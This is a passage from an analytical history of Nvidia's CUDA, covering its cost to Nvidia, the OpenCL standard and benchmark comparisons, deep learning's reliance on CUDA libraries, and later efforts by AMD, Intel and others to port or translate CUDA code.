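Huang said putting CUDA on GeForce came closer to threatening Nvidia's survival than any other strategic decision the company had made. He said it raised the cost of the GPU by 50% when the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 35%. By those figures, a chip that sold for $100 and had cost $65 to make would now cost $97.50. Gamers would not pay more for circuits they didn't use, so that left $2.50 per chip for research, salaries and profit.

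Nvidia's accounts show a much milder squeeze. According to its *Q310 Form 10Q*, gross margin was 35.1% in the nine months to October 2008 and 31.5% in the same months of 2009, while revenue fell by a fifth. The 35.1% matches the figure Huang remembered, but it already included at least some of the extra cost of CUDA, because Nvidia had been selling cards with it for nearly two years. The company lost $30.0 million in the year to January 2009 and $68.0 million in the following year, according to results published by TechPowerUp. Its adjusted gross margin recovered to 44.7% in the last quarter of that second year. A year later, Nvidia reported a record 48.1%.

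This recovery would be hard to explain if CUDA had permanently raised the cost of most of Nvidia's chips by 50%. The company may have recovered some of the money through more expensive cards for workstations and data centres, as Huang had hoped. But the bad years also coincided with a global recession and a fault in some of Nvidia's chips. NVIDIA (2010) blamed the fault on a "weak die/packaging material set" and took a charge for it. Huang's 50% figure may be accurate for certain gaming chips, but the accounts do not list their costs separately.

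It is also unclear how much of the extra chip area was due to CUDA. The GeForce 8800 had to support Microsoft's Direct3D 10, which required whole-number arithmetic and a more general set of instructions, so the chip needed both for games even without CUDA. Shared memory is a better example of a feature Nvidia added for computing, since Direct3D 10 did not need it.

Nvidia spent $197.9 million on research in the quarter to October 2009, or 22% of revenue. This covered all of its products, but it shows that the company kept investing heavily during two years of losses.

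Huang seems to have overstated the fall in Nvidia's market value. Speaking from memory, he said it dropped from perhaps $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion. NVIDIA's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* valued the shares held by outsiders alone at about $6.7 billion in July 2009. Stock markets had begun to recover by then, so the low point was certainly lower. But Nvidia had roughly 550 million shares, so a value of $1.5 billion would mean a price below $3, against about $13 that July. Huang also listed OpenCL among CUDA's competitors at launch, although it came out two years later. His account is therefore better evidence of Nvidia's reasons for the investment than of its cost.

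### Was CUDA first?

Nvidia advertised CUDA as the industry's first C compiler environment for the GPU. That is true only in a narrow sense, because Brook had let people write GPU programs in a form of C three years earlier. Owens and colleagues describe several other attempts from those years, among them Sh, which worked inside the C++ language, and Microsoft's Accelerator. The main routes compare as follows:

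| Route | Available from | What the programmer wrote | How it reached the chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaders | About 2001 | A drawing | Through OpenGL or Direct3D | Nvidia and ATI |
| Brook | December 2003 | C with additions | Through OpenGL or Direct3D | Nvidia and ATI |
| Close to Metal | November 2006 | The chip's own instructions | Directly | ATI |
| CUDA | November 2006, publicly from February 2007 | C with additions | Directly | Nvidia |

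CUDA seems to have been the first to combine a familiar language, direct access to the chip, and memory that threads could share, on a card that people were already buying for games. Brook could not offer shared memory because the chips of 2003 had none that a program could control. Nvidia was able to design the language and the hardware together.

AMD and Nvidia started six days apart, too short a gap to explain why CUDA gained tens of thousands of developers while AMD's Close to Metal disappeared. The hardware was probably part of the reason. In Hanrahan's test with the two lists, the GeForce 8800 reached 12 gigaflops through Direct3D rather than CUDA, twice the speed of ATI's X1900. However, the X1900 was an older chip that AMD was about to replace. The companies also treated developers differently. AMD began with a manual for engineers and changed its interface within a year, while Nvidia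 began with a C compiler, promised that programs would keep running, and kept paying for libraries and courses through two years of losses.

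## OpenCL's challenge and deep learning's choice of CUDA, 2008 to 2017

In 2008 CUDA programs ran only on Nvidia's chips, and programs written with AMD's development kit ran only on AMD's. Apple bought graphics chips from several companies and did not want developers to write a separate version of a program for each. With AMD, Intel, Nvidia and others, it drafted an API called OpenCL (Open Computing Language). In June 2008 Apple gave the draft to the Khronos Group, the industry consortium that maintains OpenGL.

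Khronos set up a committee to turn the draft into an open standard. According to insideHPC's *initiative for open standards for programming compute accelerators* (2008), the 20 initial members included AMD, Intel, Nvidia and IBM, along with phone makers such as Nokia and Samsung. They wanted one language for GPUs, ordinary processors and phone chips. The committee published version 1.0 in December, six months after Apple's proposal. Khronos Group's *OpenCL* (2009), a set of slides, credits this speed to a strong first draft and a shared commercial interest in working quickly.

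Nvidia had conflicting interests in OpenCL. Neil Trevett, an Nvidia vice president, chaired the committee, and TechPowerUp published his promise that Nvidia would support OpenCL on all its platforms as "an additional way" to use its GPUs. Nvidia risked little by joining, because its chips would run OpenCL programs if the standard succeeded, and it would still have CUDA if the standard failed. But each time a developer chose OpenCL over CUDA, that developer's customers became freer to buy from AMD.

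### The same program in OpenCL and CUDA

A CUDA programmer can read an OpenCL kernel without much trouble. This one adds two lists:

```
__kernel void vec_add(__global const float *a,
                      __global const float *b,
                      __global float *c)
{
    int i = get_global_id(0);
    c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

In OpenCL, the function `get_global_id(0)` gives each thread its position in the list, while a CUDA kernel calculates that position from the block and thread numbers. OpenCL calls a thread a "work-item", a block a "work-group", and CUDA's shared memory "local memory".

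The code around the kernel differs more. This table counts the commands in Khronos's example and in the equivalent program from NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Basics* (2019), a training course, without the clean-up at the end:

| Step | OpenCL commands | CUDA commands |
|---|---|---|
| Find a GPU and open a queue for its work | 4 | 0 |
| Reserve memory for three lists and copy two of them to the card | 3 | 5 |
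| Compile the kernel | 3 | 0 |
| Tell the kernel where its data is | 3 | 0 |
| Run the kernel | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the answer back | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 7 |

An OpenCL program needs more commands than a CUDA program because its developer does not know in advance which company's chip it will run on. When the program starts, it finds the available processors, selects one and passes the kernel's source code to the chip company's compiler. A CUDA program runs on an Nvidia GPU, so the developer compiles the kernel beforehand, and the command that launches the kernel also passes the data's location.

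These extra commands are more of a nuisance than a barrier, because programmers can write them once and reuse them, but they do put newcomers off. Physicists who tried both APIs judged OpenCL's syntax and procedure difficult for a beginner, although they noted that an ordinary C or C++ compiler could build the program (*Investigation of heterogeneous computing platforms for real-time data analysis*, 2018).

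Khronos had accepted this drawback deliberately. Its slides were written to present OpenCL as aimed mainly at expert developers, with no "convenience" functions, because Khronos expected other companies to build libraries and easier-to-use tools on top. AMD had made the same assumption about Close to Metal, whereas Nvidia wrote CUDA's main libraries itself.

### How much slower was OpenCL?

Both APIs ran on Nvidia's cards, so researchers could compare them on identical hardware. Karimi, Dickson and Hamze (2010), in *A Performance Comparison of CUDA and OpenCL*, used a program from their employer, the quantum computing company D-Wave, that simulates systems of 8 to 128 quantum bits. They translated its CUDA kernel into OpenCL with four kinds of small change, mostly new names for the same things, but had to rewrite the code that sets up the GPU and moves data. They then solved each of seven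 problems ten times with each API on a GeForce GTX 260. Four of the seven show the pattern:

| Quantum bits | Kernel, CUDA | Kernel, OpenCL | OpenCL slower by | Whole program, CUDA | Whole program, OpenCL | OpenCL slower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.96 s | 2.23 s | 14% | 2.94 s | 4.28 s | 46% |
| 32 | 7.65 s | 9.01 s | 18% | 10.16 s | 12.84 s | 26% |
| 72 | 25.94 s | 42.17 s | 63% | 32.77 s | 54.85 s | 67% |
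| 128 | 100.76 s | 113.54 s | 13% | 123.54 s | 142.92 s | 16% |

CUDA was faster in every test, but the OpenCL kernel's disadvantage rose from 18% to 63% and then fell to 13% as the problem grew. A fixed overhead on every calculation would have produced a steadier gap. Karimi and colleagues attributed the changes in performance to the size of the program's data structures and their position in the card's memory, which are specific to this algorithm. In the smallest problem, most of the lost time fell outside the kernel, in a stage that included compiling it, and such a delay matters in a three-second job but hardly at all in one that runs overnight.

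Testing a single program cannot show whether a speed difference comes from the API or its compiler. *A Comprehensive Performance Comparison of CUDA and OpenCL* (Fang, Varbanescu and Sips, 2011) tested 16 programs on a GeForce GTX 280 and a GTX 480. Two of the programs measured only the chips' top speed. In these, OpenCL matched CUDA in arithmetic and moved data 8.5% faster on the GTX 280 and 2.4% faster on the GTX 480, so the API did not keep programmers from the hardware's full speed. CUDA was no more than 30% faster on most of the 14 realistic programs.

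Fang and colleagues then looked for the cause of each large gap:

- In two scientific programs, only the CUDA version used texture memory, a cache designed for images that also speeds up scattered reads. Without it, the CUDA versions fell to between 44% and 88% of their former speed, and the two APIs performed about equally.
- In a simulation of waves, the CUDA version told the compiler to unroll an extra loop, which means writing out its repetitions to save the work of counting them. With that instruction removed from the CUDA version, the APIs tied on the newer card and OpenCL led by 15% on the older one.
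- In an image filter, only the OpenCL version kept the filter's values in a special fast memory. It ran 3.2 times as fast as the CUDA version on the GTX 280. The newer card had a general cache that made this trick unnecessary, and there CUDA was ahead.
- In the Fourier transform, the two kernels were the same and the gap was the largest of all. OpenCL's compiler had produced 521 arithmetic instructions where CUDA's produced 220, and 188 instructions for jumps and decisions where CUDA's needed 4.

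In the first three cases, people had tuned one version more than the other. OpenCL was partly responsible for the first, because it left out some chip-specific features to stay portable. The fourth gap came from the compilers. Both translated kernels into Nvidia's intermediate code, PTX, which the same final translator then processed. Fang and colleagues assumed that CUDA's compiler was better because it had been used more heavily. In the wave simulation, adding the same extra unrolling instruction to the OpenCL version slowed it to about half of CUDA's speed on one card and two-thirds on the other, which also suggests that the OpenCL compiler was immature.

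They concluded that OpenCL had no reason to be slower than CUDA in a fair comparison, meaning one where every stage is the same, including the compilers. This implies that the API was not slow by design, but it would not have helped a scientist who needed a Fourier transform in 2011, because she had to use the compiler available then.

In other tests too, OpenCL's speed penalty depended on the program and on who wrote the driver. *Astrophysical Supercomputing with GPUs* (2010) reports that a simulation of bodies attracting each other ran 40% to 55% faster in CUDA on one Nvidia Tesla system, while Apple's version of OpenCL was competitive with CUDA. It also reports that a calculation of gravitational waves took equally long with either. In *Benchmarking OpenCL, OpenACC, OpenMP, and CUDA* (2017), seven of the named programs ran about equally fast in both, OpenCL was clearly better on two, and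 CUDA was clearly better on three. An average loss of perhaps 10% or 20% would seem acceptable in exchange for a free choice of chip, if the same code had also run well on the other chips.

### Why portable code still needs tuning

Fang and colleagues moved their OpenCL programs to an AMD Radeon HD 5870, an Intel processor and the Cell, a processor best known from Sony's PlayStation 3. Most gave correct answers after small changes, and on the Radeon most were about as fast as on the GTX 280. Code written for GPUs ran poorly on the Intel processor. One program, which swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, first copied data into local memory, which is good practice on a GPU. The Intel chip already cached the data automatically, so the unnecessary copying made the program 11 times slower. In another program, 32 threads shared each row of a matrix. This suits a chip with hundreds of cores, but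 on the four-core Intel processor it was 30 times slower than the simpler version.

Some code failed outright. A sorting program assumed that threads ran in groups of 32, as they do on Nvidia's chips. Groups on AMD's chips had 64, so half the threads in each group did nothing and the list came out in the wrong order. On the Cell processor, four programs stopped because the chip ran out of registers or local memory.

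Karimi and colleagues had encountered a milder version of the problem. AMD's compiler did not let a kernel reserve memory in advance, so they had to pass in the arrays from outside and calculate each position in them by hand. The revised source code compiled for both companies' chips, though a program compiled for one would not run on the other.

OpenCL therefore reduced the cost of a port but did not eliminate it. In the game example with a $150,000 port, a common language might save the studio from rewriting the code, but the studio would still have to test it and do much of the tuning. Direct3D had spared game studios more of this work because the graphics chip's fixed circuits and the vendor's driver handled much of the drawing, while OpenCL left programmers to manage threads and memory.

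### Why OpenCL did not displace CUDA

The people who know this contest best took sides in it. Wilt worked on both CUDA and Direct3D and says he has always been on the proprietary side. Chris Lattner was a lead engineer on OpenCL at Apple and now runs Modular, which sells a rival to CUDA. His account in Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 5* is more detailed than Wilt's, but he has a commercial reason to describe both CUDA and committee standards as failures.

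Lattner puts much of the blame on the committee's pace. Apple wanted to add features quickly, while the committee had to reach agreement among competitors who hid their plans from each other until their chips were on sale. The release dates only partly support him. Version 1.1 came out in June 2010, 1.2 in November 2011 and 2.0 in November 2013, and Microsoft had taken longer than either gap to go from Direct3D 9 to 10. Getting working drivers was the bigger problem. The consultancy StreamHPC complained in a 2011 blog post, *OpenCL vs CUDA Misconceptions*, that Nvidia's drivers for version 1.1 were already a year old. Nvidia did not support version 1.2 until 2015.

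Apple had also given Khronos a specification without a complete implementation that other companies could adopt, so each chip maker wrote its own, with its own bugs and extensions. Andreas Klöckner, who maintains several OpenCL packages, reviewed these implementations in *the state of opencl for scientific computing in 2018* (2018). Nvidia's generally worked well, AMD's new one had only just become usable on his machine, and Apple's was "borderline unusable due to bugs". He was still optimistic about OpenCL and thought it differed little from CUDA except in spelling.

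Lattner calls Nvidia's OpenCL support "token" and deliberately hobbled. Klöckner got the impression that Nvidia had a "vested interest" in weak support, and pointed to missing debugging tools and late versions. He also mentioned reports that OpenCL was sometimes faster than CUDA and sometimes slower, which are hard to reconcile with sabotage and fit neglect better. Nvidia gained no more from an OpenCL program than from the same program in CUDA, so it had little reason to spend money on a better OpenCL compiler. Microsoft was in a similar position with OpenGL drivers in 1997, except that it could also withhold tools from other chip makers.

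Lattner's strongest technical example is too recent to explain CUDA's lead. He says OpenCL programs often run five to ten times slower than native ones because the standard cannot use Tensor Cores, Nvidia's circuits for multiplying small matrices. Nvidia introduced those in 2017, when most AI researchers had already settled on CUDA. Khronos did not publish a draft extension for such circuits until May 2026, and PenguinPulse's *OpenCL Working Group Publishes Draft Cooperative Matrix Extensions for ML* (2026) names Arm, Intel and Qualcomm as companies that helped develop it.

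Apple's withdrawal has a similar problem of timing. Apple introduced its own API, Metal, in 2014, never brought OpenCL to the iPhone, and told Mac developers in 2018 to move to Metal, as AppleInsider's *OpenGL, OpenCL deprecated in favor of Metal 2 in macOS 10.14 Mojave* reported. OpenCL lost the support of the company that created it, but few people trained large neural networks on Macs. Apple probably did more harm by maintaining OpenCL poorly for years. Roosendaal (2018), in *Apple deprecates OpenGL and OpenCL*, wrote on behalf of the 3D program Blender that the Mac's support for OpenCL, OpenGL and CUDA "was always behind".

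OpenCL's shortage of libraries seems to have mattered most. Nvidia kept writing and retuning libraries for CUDA because they increased sales of its chips, and no company had an equal reason to do the same for every vendor's chips. AMD wrote some OpenCL libraries, but it had less money and tuned them mainly for its own cards.

Libraries did not matter to Bitcoin miners, who around 2011 mostly chose AMD's cards and OpenCL. They bought graphics cards to repeat one short calculation as cheaply as possible, and AMD's cards were better at the integer arithmetic it needed. The calculation took far less code than neural networks did, so a single volunteer could write and tune the whole kernel.

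### AlexNet and the code that followed it

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. A computer adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, until the answers are right. For images, researchers use convolution, in which the network slides a small grid of weights over the picture and adds up the products at each position. The same arithmetic repeats at thousands of positions in millions of pictures, which suits a GPU well.

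Several groups had noticed this by 2009. That year Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported training one kind of network up to 70 times faster on a graphics card than on a dual-core processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto convinced most of the field with a network, later called AlexNet, that they entered in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

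AlexNet had 60 million weights, too many to train in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GeForce GTX 580. Krizhevsky split the network evenly between two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training on 1.2 million photographs took five to six days. He wrote the convolution code in CUDA and published it, so other groups could start from a fast program that ran on a gaming card.

GPUs made research on large neural networks cheap enough for almost anyone to repeat. Lattner (2025), in *How did CUDA succeed?*, writes that AlexNet proved GPUs "essential" to progress in AI. That is slightly too strong, because in 2012, the year of AlexNet, a team at Google trained a much larger network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. But few universities had that many cores, and in 2013 a group from Stanford and Nvidia trained a network similar in size to Google's on three computers with GPUs.

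Deep learning researchers could also have used AMD's cards. The Radeon HD 7970, which went on sale in January 2012, had as much memory as Nvidia's older GTX 580 and a theoretical peak of 3.8 trillion operations a second, against the GTX 580's 1.6 trillion. Peak figures are a poor guide to the speed of a real program, and Nvidia released a faster card of its own that March, but a researcher starting out in 2013 had no obvious reason in the hardware to prefer Nvidia. She could download Krizhevsky's program, but it ran only on Nvidia cards, so with a Radeon she would first have had to write her own. Because she had no old code to rewrite, her choice of Nvidia is better evidence of a network effect than of switching costs.

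### cuDNN and the frameworks

By 2014 many groups had written their own convolution kernels, which they had to retune for every new generation of chips. That September Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of common neural network operations, so that groups would no longer have to write and tune their own.

Caffe, a popular framework from the University of California, Berkeley, turned convolution into matrix multiplication, for which Nvidia already had fast code. It copied the patch of image under each position of the grid of weights into a large matrix. The patches overlap, so with a 3 by 3 grid that moves one pixel at a time, the matrix holds about nine copies of every pixel and fills the card's memory. Nvidia's cuDNN instead built the matrix a small piece at a time in shared memory and never stored all of it. Sharan Chetlur and colleagues, who described cuDNN in a 2014 paper, found that adding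 it to Caffe made a standard model 36% faster and saved memory.

At that rate, a six-day training run takes about four and a half days. The gain looks modest because Caffe already had decent CUDA code. A company with a new chip and no library would have to match both that code and the improvement.

In December 2014, Facebook researchers published convolution code that used a mathematical shortcut to beat cuDNN on many common network layers, and in 2015 the start-up Nervana Systems used a different shortcut to go faster still. Nvidia later added both kinds of method to its library. All of this code ran on Nvidia's chips, so other companies paid for part of the tuning that made those chips more attractive.

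Frameworks then let people who had never written a kernel use the libraries. Caffe ran on GPUs through CUDA, as did Torch, an older framework that Facebook used heavily. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015 with GPU support only for Nvidia's cards. PyTorch, which Facebook developed in 2016 and released in early 2017, also began with CUDA. A researcher could request a convolution in one line of Python, and the framework would call cuDNN, which chose a kernel to suit the card.

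Volunteers and smaller companies tried to bring OpenCL to these frameworks. One programmer, Hugh Perkins, wrote a version of Torch that could run AlexNet and several later networks on AMD, Intel and Nvidia cards. In a 2016 paper, he identified convolution, the operation cuDNN was built to speed up, as the main thing still to improve.

Google and Facebook could have paid for a proper alternative to CUDA. Lattner, who has also worked at Google, says the companies' best engineers had more urgent work, such as improving products, and that Google was putting its hardware effort into its own chips. Nvidia offered to do the tuning for free, and the companies accepted. Spulber argues that large users can coordinate to escape lock-in, but this assumes they think the effort is worthwhile, and in 2015 Nvidia's cards were fast and the companies were still spending little on them.

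Deep learning frameworks changed how the feedback loop worked. Early CUDA users had stayed partly because they had learned its commands. Most of the new users knew only a framework, and their own code contained hardly any CUDA, so in principle they could change chips without rewriting it. But the framework would work on another chip only if somebody supplied every operation that its users might call.

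In *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 6*, Lattner (2025) counts thousands of operations in recent versions of PyTorch. One programmer on PyTorch's developer forum listed 20 that every new kind of chip needs, such as sorting and finding the largest values (*Why so many HW backend and nobody cooperate?*). He found none of them very hard, but "it is all work to do", and each chip maker was doing it separately. If a framework has 2,000 operations and an engineer needs two days to write and test each one, the work would take one person about 18 years, not counting the time to tune the important ones or adapt them to next year's chip.

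A rival could copy the CUDA language fairly easily, as the four small changes in the D-Wave kernel suggest. After 2014, a rival also had to copy a large body of tuned code that Nvidia and its users kept expanding.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued more broadly in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had convolutional networks and the standard method of training them by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at doing large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Other approaches to AI suited those processors better and got most of the attention. Neural networks succeeded only after companies had developed GPUs, which are parallel processors, for video games.

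Libraries can steer research in the same way. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, reported that capsule networks, which replace the single numbers in a convolution with small matrices, ran slowly because no vendor had written tuned code for that operation. Few researchers will spend months on an idea they can hardly test, and with so few users, vendors have no reason to write the code.

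There are good objections to Hooker's argument. Neural networks lacked more than hardware in the 1980s. AlexNet also needed newer training techniques and over a million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected before about 2009. It is also unclear what "better" means for an idea that costs a hundred times as much to run. Nobody can observe how the losing ideas would have done with thirty years of suitable chips, the difficulty David raised about judging path dependence in general.

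The lottery helps to explain why AI moved to GPUs, but it explains less about the choice of Nvidia and CUDA, because AMD made GPUs too and OpenCL could program both companies' chips. The shared code and libraries are a better explanation for that choice.

Chip makers can also change their hardware to suit the research, as Nvidia did with the Tensor Cores of 2017. Hooker expected such changes to make the problem worse. Researchers whose networks consisted mostly of matrix multiplication got a chip several times faster than the last one, while those whose ideas relied on other operations gained much less and fell further behind.

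## Copying and translating CUDA, 2016 to 2026

After asking programmers to learn Close to Metal, Brook+ and OpenCL, AMD began to imitate CUDA in April 2016. It released ROCm, a package of open-source software for computing on its GPUs. ROCm included HIP, a language that keeps most of CUDA's commands under new names. Other programmers have since built tools that compile unmodified CUDA source code for AMD's chips, or that translate compiled CUDA programs as they run.

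*Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) notes that CUDA's compiler, driver library and mathematics libraries are all closed. Rivals therefore cannot reuse them and have to write their own versions, then find out by testing whether these behave like the originals.

### Rewriting the source code

These are four lines from a CUDA program and their equivalents in HIP:

```
CUDA
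    cudaMalloc(&a, size);
    add<<<3907, 256>>>(a, b, c, n);
    cublasSgemm(...);
    cudaFree(a);

HIP
    hipMalloc(&a, size);
    add<<<3907, 256>>>(a, b, c, n);
    hipblasSgemm(...);
    hipFree(a);
```

The kernel `add` itself does not change. To move a whole program, a developer goes through these steps:

1. AMD's free converter, HIPIFY, reads the CUDA source. *HPCTransCompile* (2025) explains that it can analyse the code's structure as a compiler does, which is safer than searching for words and replacing them.
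2. HIPIFY puts in the HIP names and replaces calls to Nvidia's libraries with calls to AMD's.
3. The developer fixes whatever HIPIFY could not convert and changes the files that control how the program is built.
4. AMD's compiler turns the result into instructions for an AMD chip. The same HIP source also compiles for Nvidia's chips.

Most of the work is in the third step. In *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming* (2025), Pavlidakis, Kitching and colleagues point out that HIP does not accept PTX, the Nvidia intermediate code that some programmers write directly into their fastest kernels. They work for a company that sells an alternative to HIP, but this limit is easy to check. Kernels that assume groups of 32 threads can also give wrong answers on some AMD chips, as the OpenCL sorting program did. According to *ParEval-Repo* (2025), the developer of a large project may also have to change how files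 connect to each other and how the program divides its work.

Sometimes a CUDA library has a function that AMD's version lacks. *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability of FFT-Based GPU-Accelerated Algorithms for Block-Triangular Toeplitz Matrices* (2025) suggests adding the missing function to a private copy of AMD's library. This is possible because AMD publishes the source, but someone still has to write and tune the function.

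After the first conversion, the team has to keep the CUDA and AMD versions in step. It can maintain one program with a file that swaps the names, and update that file whenever somebody uses a new CUDA command. Or it can keep only the CUDA source and run HIPIFY every time it builds the AMD version. The second method is easier to sustain, but the team's programmers continue to write CUDA.

AMD released ROCm 10 in August 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *AMD ROCm 10 adds AI-native developer experience*). It supports data-centre chips, gaming cards and the graphics built into laptop processors, on Windows and Linux. HIP programs have also begun to run on other companies' hardware. A tool called chipStar compiles CUDA and HIP kernels to run through OpenCL, and three scientific programs have used it to move from HIP to the Intel GPUs of the Aurora supercomputer (Khronos Group, 2026). CUDA code can therefore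 now run on other chips through OpenCL, which programmers had passed over in favour of CUDA.

Intel chose a language that looks less like CUDA. SYCL is an open standard from Khronos in which the programmer writes ordinary C++ and marks the parts that should run in parallel. The addition of two lists becomes:

```
q.parallel_for(n, [=](auto i) { c[i] = a[i] + b[i]; });
```

Here `q` is a queue of work for the chip the program has selected. Intel's converter, SYCLomatic, rewrites the parts of a CUDA project it can match and inserts warnings where the conversion is uncertain. TechSpot reported in July 2026 that SYCLomatic converts about 90% of the code. At that rate, a programmer with 20,000 lines of CUDA would still have to fix 2,000 of them, probably among the hardest.

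SYCL compilers exist for Intel, AMD and Nvidia GPUs, but they do not guarantee good speed on those chips. *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection* (2026) draws on several years of work by particle physicists, who ported the same test programs to SYCL, HIP and other systems. They found that features of a program's code can significantly affect how well it runs with each system. A team may therefore have to know its program well before choosing a system to port it to.

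### Recompiling CUDA unchanged

Spectral Compute, a London company with about 30 employees, sells a compiler called SCALE that needs no conversion. It works like this:

1. The developer installs SCALE and names the AMD chip that the program should run on.
2. The developer builds the program as usual. The build files call for Nvidia's compiler, and SCALE's compiler runs in its place and accepts the same options.
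3. SCALE turns the kernels, including any PTX inside them, into AMD's instructions.
4. When the program runs, SCALE's own versions of CUDA's commands reserve memory and launch kernels. Calls to some of Nvidia's mathematics libraries go to AMD's equivalents.

Nvidia has never published a formal specification for the CUDA language, so the engineers had none to work from. In practice, correct CUDA is whatever Nvidia's compiler accepts, and many programs depend on its quirks, so Spectral Compute had to reproduce those too. For programs that expect groups of 32 threads, SCALE can split an AMD group of 64 in two. Many programs also check an Nvidia chip's version number before they use a feature, so SCALE has to present each AMD chip under a suitable Nvidia number.

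In March 2025 Pavlidakis and colleagues reported that SCALE supported 47% of the commands in CUDA's main API, 22% of those in its lower-level driver API and 80% of its mathematical functions. This was enough for 13 well-known open-source projects. Eight of them had no AMD version, though for two of those eight the researchers could run only the projects' own tests. Most programs use a small part of CUDA, but a program fails if even one command it needs is missing. If a program calls 50 different commands and each has a 99% chance of working, the program has about a 60% chance of working.

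All the evidence on SCALE's speed comes from its maker, Spectral Compute. In the 2025 paper, programs compiled with SCALE ran about as fast as those compiled with AMD's own compiler on standard tests, but slower on two larger programs, including llama.cpp, which runs language models. The company now advertises code that runs 5.94 times as fast as HIP on AMD's chips. TechSpot describes gains close to six times "in some cases", so the figure looks more like a best result than a typical one.

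In July 2026 Spectral Compute was still planning PyTorch support for SCALE. Until then, SCALE is mainly useful to scientists and companies with their own CUDA code, and most AI researchers have little of that. Laboratories can use it for free, and it has been tested on Frontier, an AMD-based supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

### Translating finished programs

SCALE is no help to somebody who has bought a CUDA program without its source code. ZLUDA, an open-source project by the programmer Andrzej Janik, works on the finished program:

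1. The user starts the program through ZLUDA's launcher, which makes it load ZLUDA's files where it would normally load Nvidia's driver.
2. The program asks the driver to prepare a kernel and hands over the PTX version.
3. ZLUDA compiles the PTX for the user's AMD card and stores the result for next time.
4. When the program calls a library such as cuBLAS or cuDNN, ZLUDA passes the work to AMD's nearest equivalent.

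ZLUDA translates CUDA programs from their PTX, the readable, documented code that also lets old programs run on Nvidia's new chips. A file containing only one chip's machine code would not include this version of the program.

CUDA programs and libraries depend on undocumented functions in Nvidia's driver, which Nvidia can change at any time. Janik has to work out what these functions do by recording programs as they run. ZLUDA's *Quick start* warns that the current version probably won't work with a given application yet. ZLUDA supports AMD's gaming cards from the Radeon RX 5000 series onwards, but not the server chips that AI companies buy, and it doesn't support Nvidia's ray-tracing system. But it runs llama.cpp at full speed with the right settings.

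ZLUDA's funding, like its compatibility, has been unreliable. Janik started the project in 2020 for Intel's chips and dropped it in 2021. AMD then secretly funded it for two years. Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* reports that during this time ZLUDA identified every Radeon card only as "Graphics Device" so that benchmark programs would not reveal AMD's involvement. AMD stopped paying in 2024, and Janik published the code, believing he had the company's permission. That August, AMD's lawyers said the permission was not binding, and he had to rebuild from an older version.

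An unnamed sponsor paid for the next stage and then withdrew too. ZLUDA was again a "weekend project" by the release of version 6 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. That version added fixes for PyTorch and early support for the physics effects of old games, which made Mafia II, from 2010, run three times as fast. Janik said he now worked on whatever he found most entertaining, which would not reassure a company with a data centre.

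AMD probably had more than legal reasons for giving up on ZLUDA. Customers who buy thousands of chips have their own source code and can use HIP, so ZLUDA would mostly have helped people with one gaming card and a program they could not change.

### How well ported software runs

In 2023 Fraser Mince, Sara Hooker and colleagues made the first large measurement of how well AI frameworks move between chips. They took a sample of functions from PyTorch, TensorFlow and Google's JAX, including the most popular ones, and ran each on Nvidia's GPUs and on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. They found that 44% of the PyTorch functions failed wholly or partly on the TPUs, as did 22% of the TensorFlow functions on the GPUs. Of the PyTorch functions they timed, 81% took more than ten times as long on a TPU as on a GPU.

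These results are out of date because Google and others have since rewritten much of the software. They also concern a chip that differs from a GPU far more than AMD's chips do. A function that takes a few microseconds on its own may be slow only because of its startup time, which would matter less in a full training run. Still, the study shows that in 2023 a program written in a framework would not necessarily run on other hardware.

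The research firm SemiAnalysis tested AMD directly. In December 2024, after five months of work, it compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200 for training language models. The MI300X had more memory and a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but it did worse at multiplying matrices:

| Chip | Theoretical peak, 16-bit | Measured speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 teraflops | about 720 teraflops | 73% |
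| AMD MI300X | 1,307 teraflops | about 620 teraflops | 47% |

SemiAnalysis blamed AMD's software. Nvidia's worked as supplied, but AMD's public release had so many bugs that the testers needed regular help from AMD's engineers, who gave them special versions that ran much faster but took hours to build. An ordinary customer would not have got that help. ROCm was more than eight years old by then, so bugs on this scale suggest that AMD had not only started late but also spent too little on testing.

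SemiAnalysis later benchmarked inference, which means running a finished model for its users. In May 2025 it found that AMD's chips could do some of this work more cheaply for companies that owned them. For companies that rented, Nvidia was always the better deal, because few cloud providers offered AMD's chips and the lack of competition kept their rental prices high. Better kernels would not remove this network effect. SemiAnalysis began running its tests nightly in October 2025, and by early 2026 it was reporting that AMD's techniques for speeding up inference worked well individually but lost much of their benefit when combined.

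Meta has since published much better results for training. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes moving its recommendation models from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. Meta first ported the software directly. It then changed the models to use the MI350X's memory, which is 1.6 times as large as the B200's, wrote a formula that picks the best kernel for each matrix without trial runs, and tuned the kernels for AMD's design. These changes made training up to 1.5 times as fast, so the direct port had left up to a third of the attainable speed unused.

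After this work, the AMD chips performed about as well as Nvidia's overall. Matrix multiplication was still weaker, partly because Nvidia's library was more mature for matrices of unusual shapes. Meta now trains on tens of thousands of MI350X chips, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* says Meta uses hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference. The most direct test of lock-in is to tune the same task properly for both chips, and this work comes close to that. By that test, much of Nvidia's advantage at Meta came from past tuning. But the published results cover only one kind of model and don't give either chip's price.

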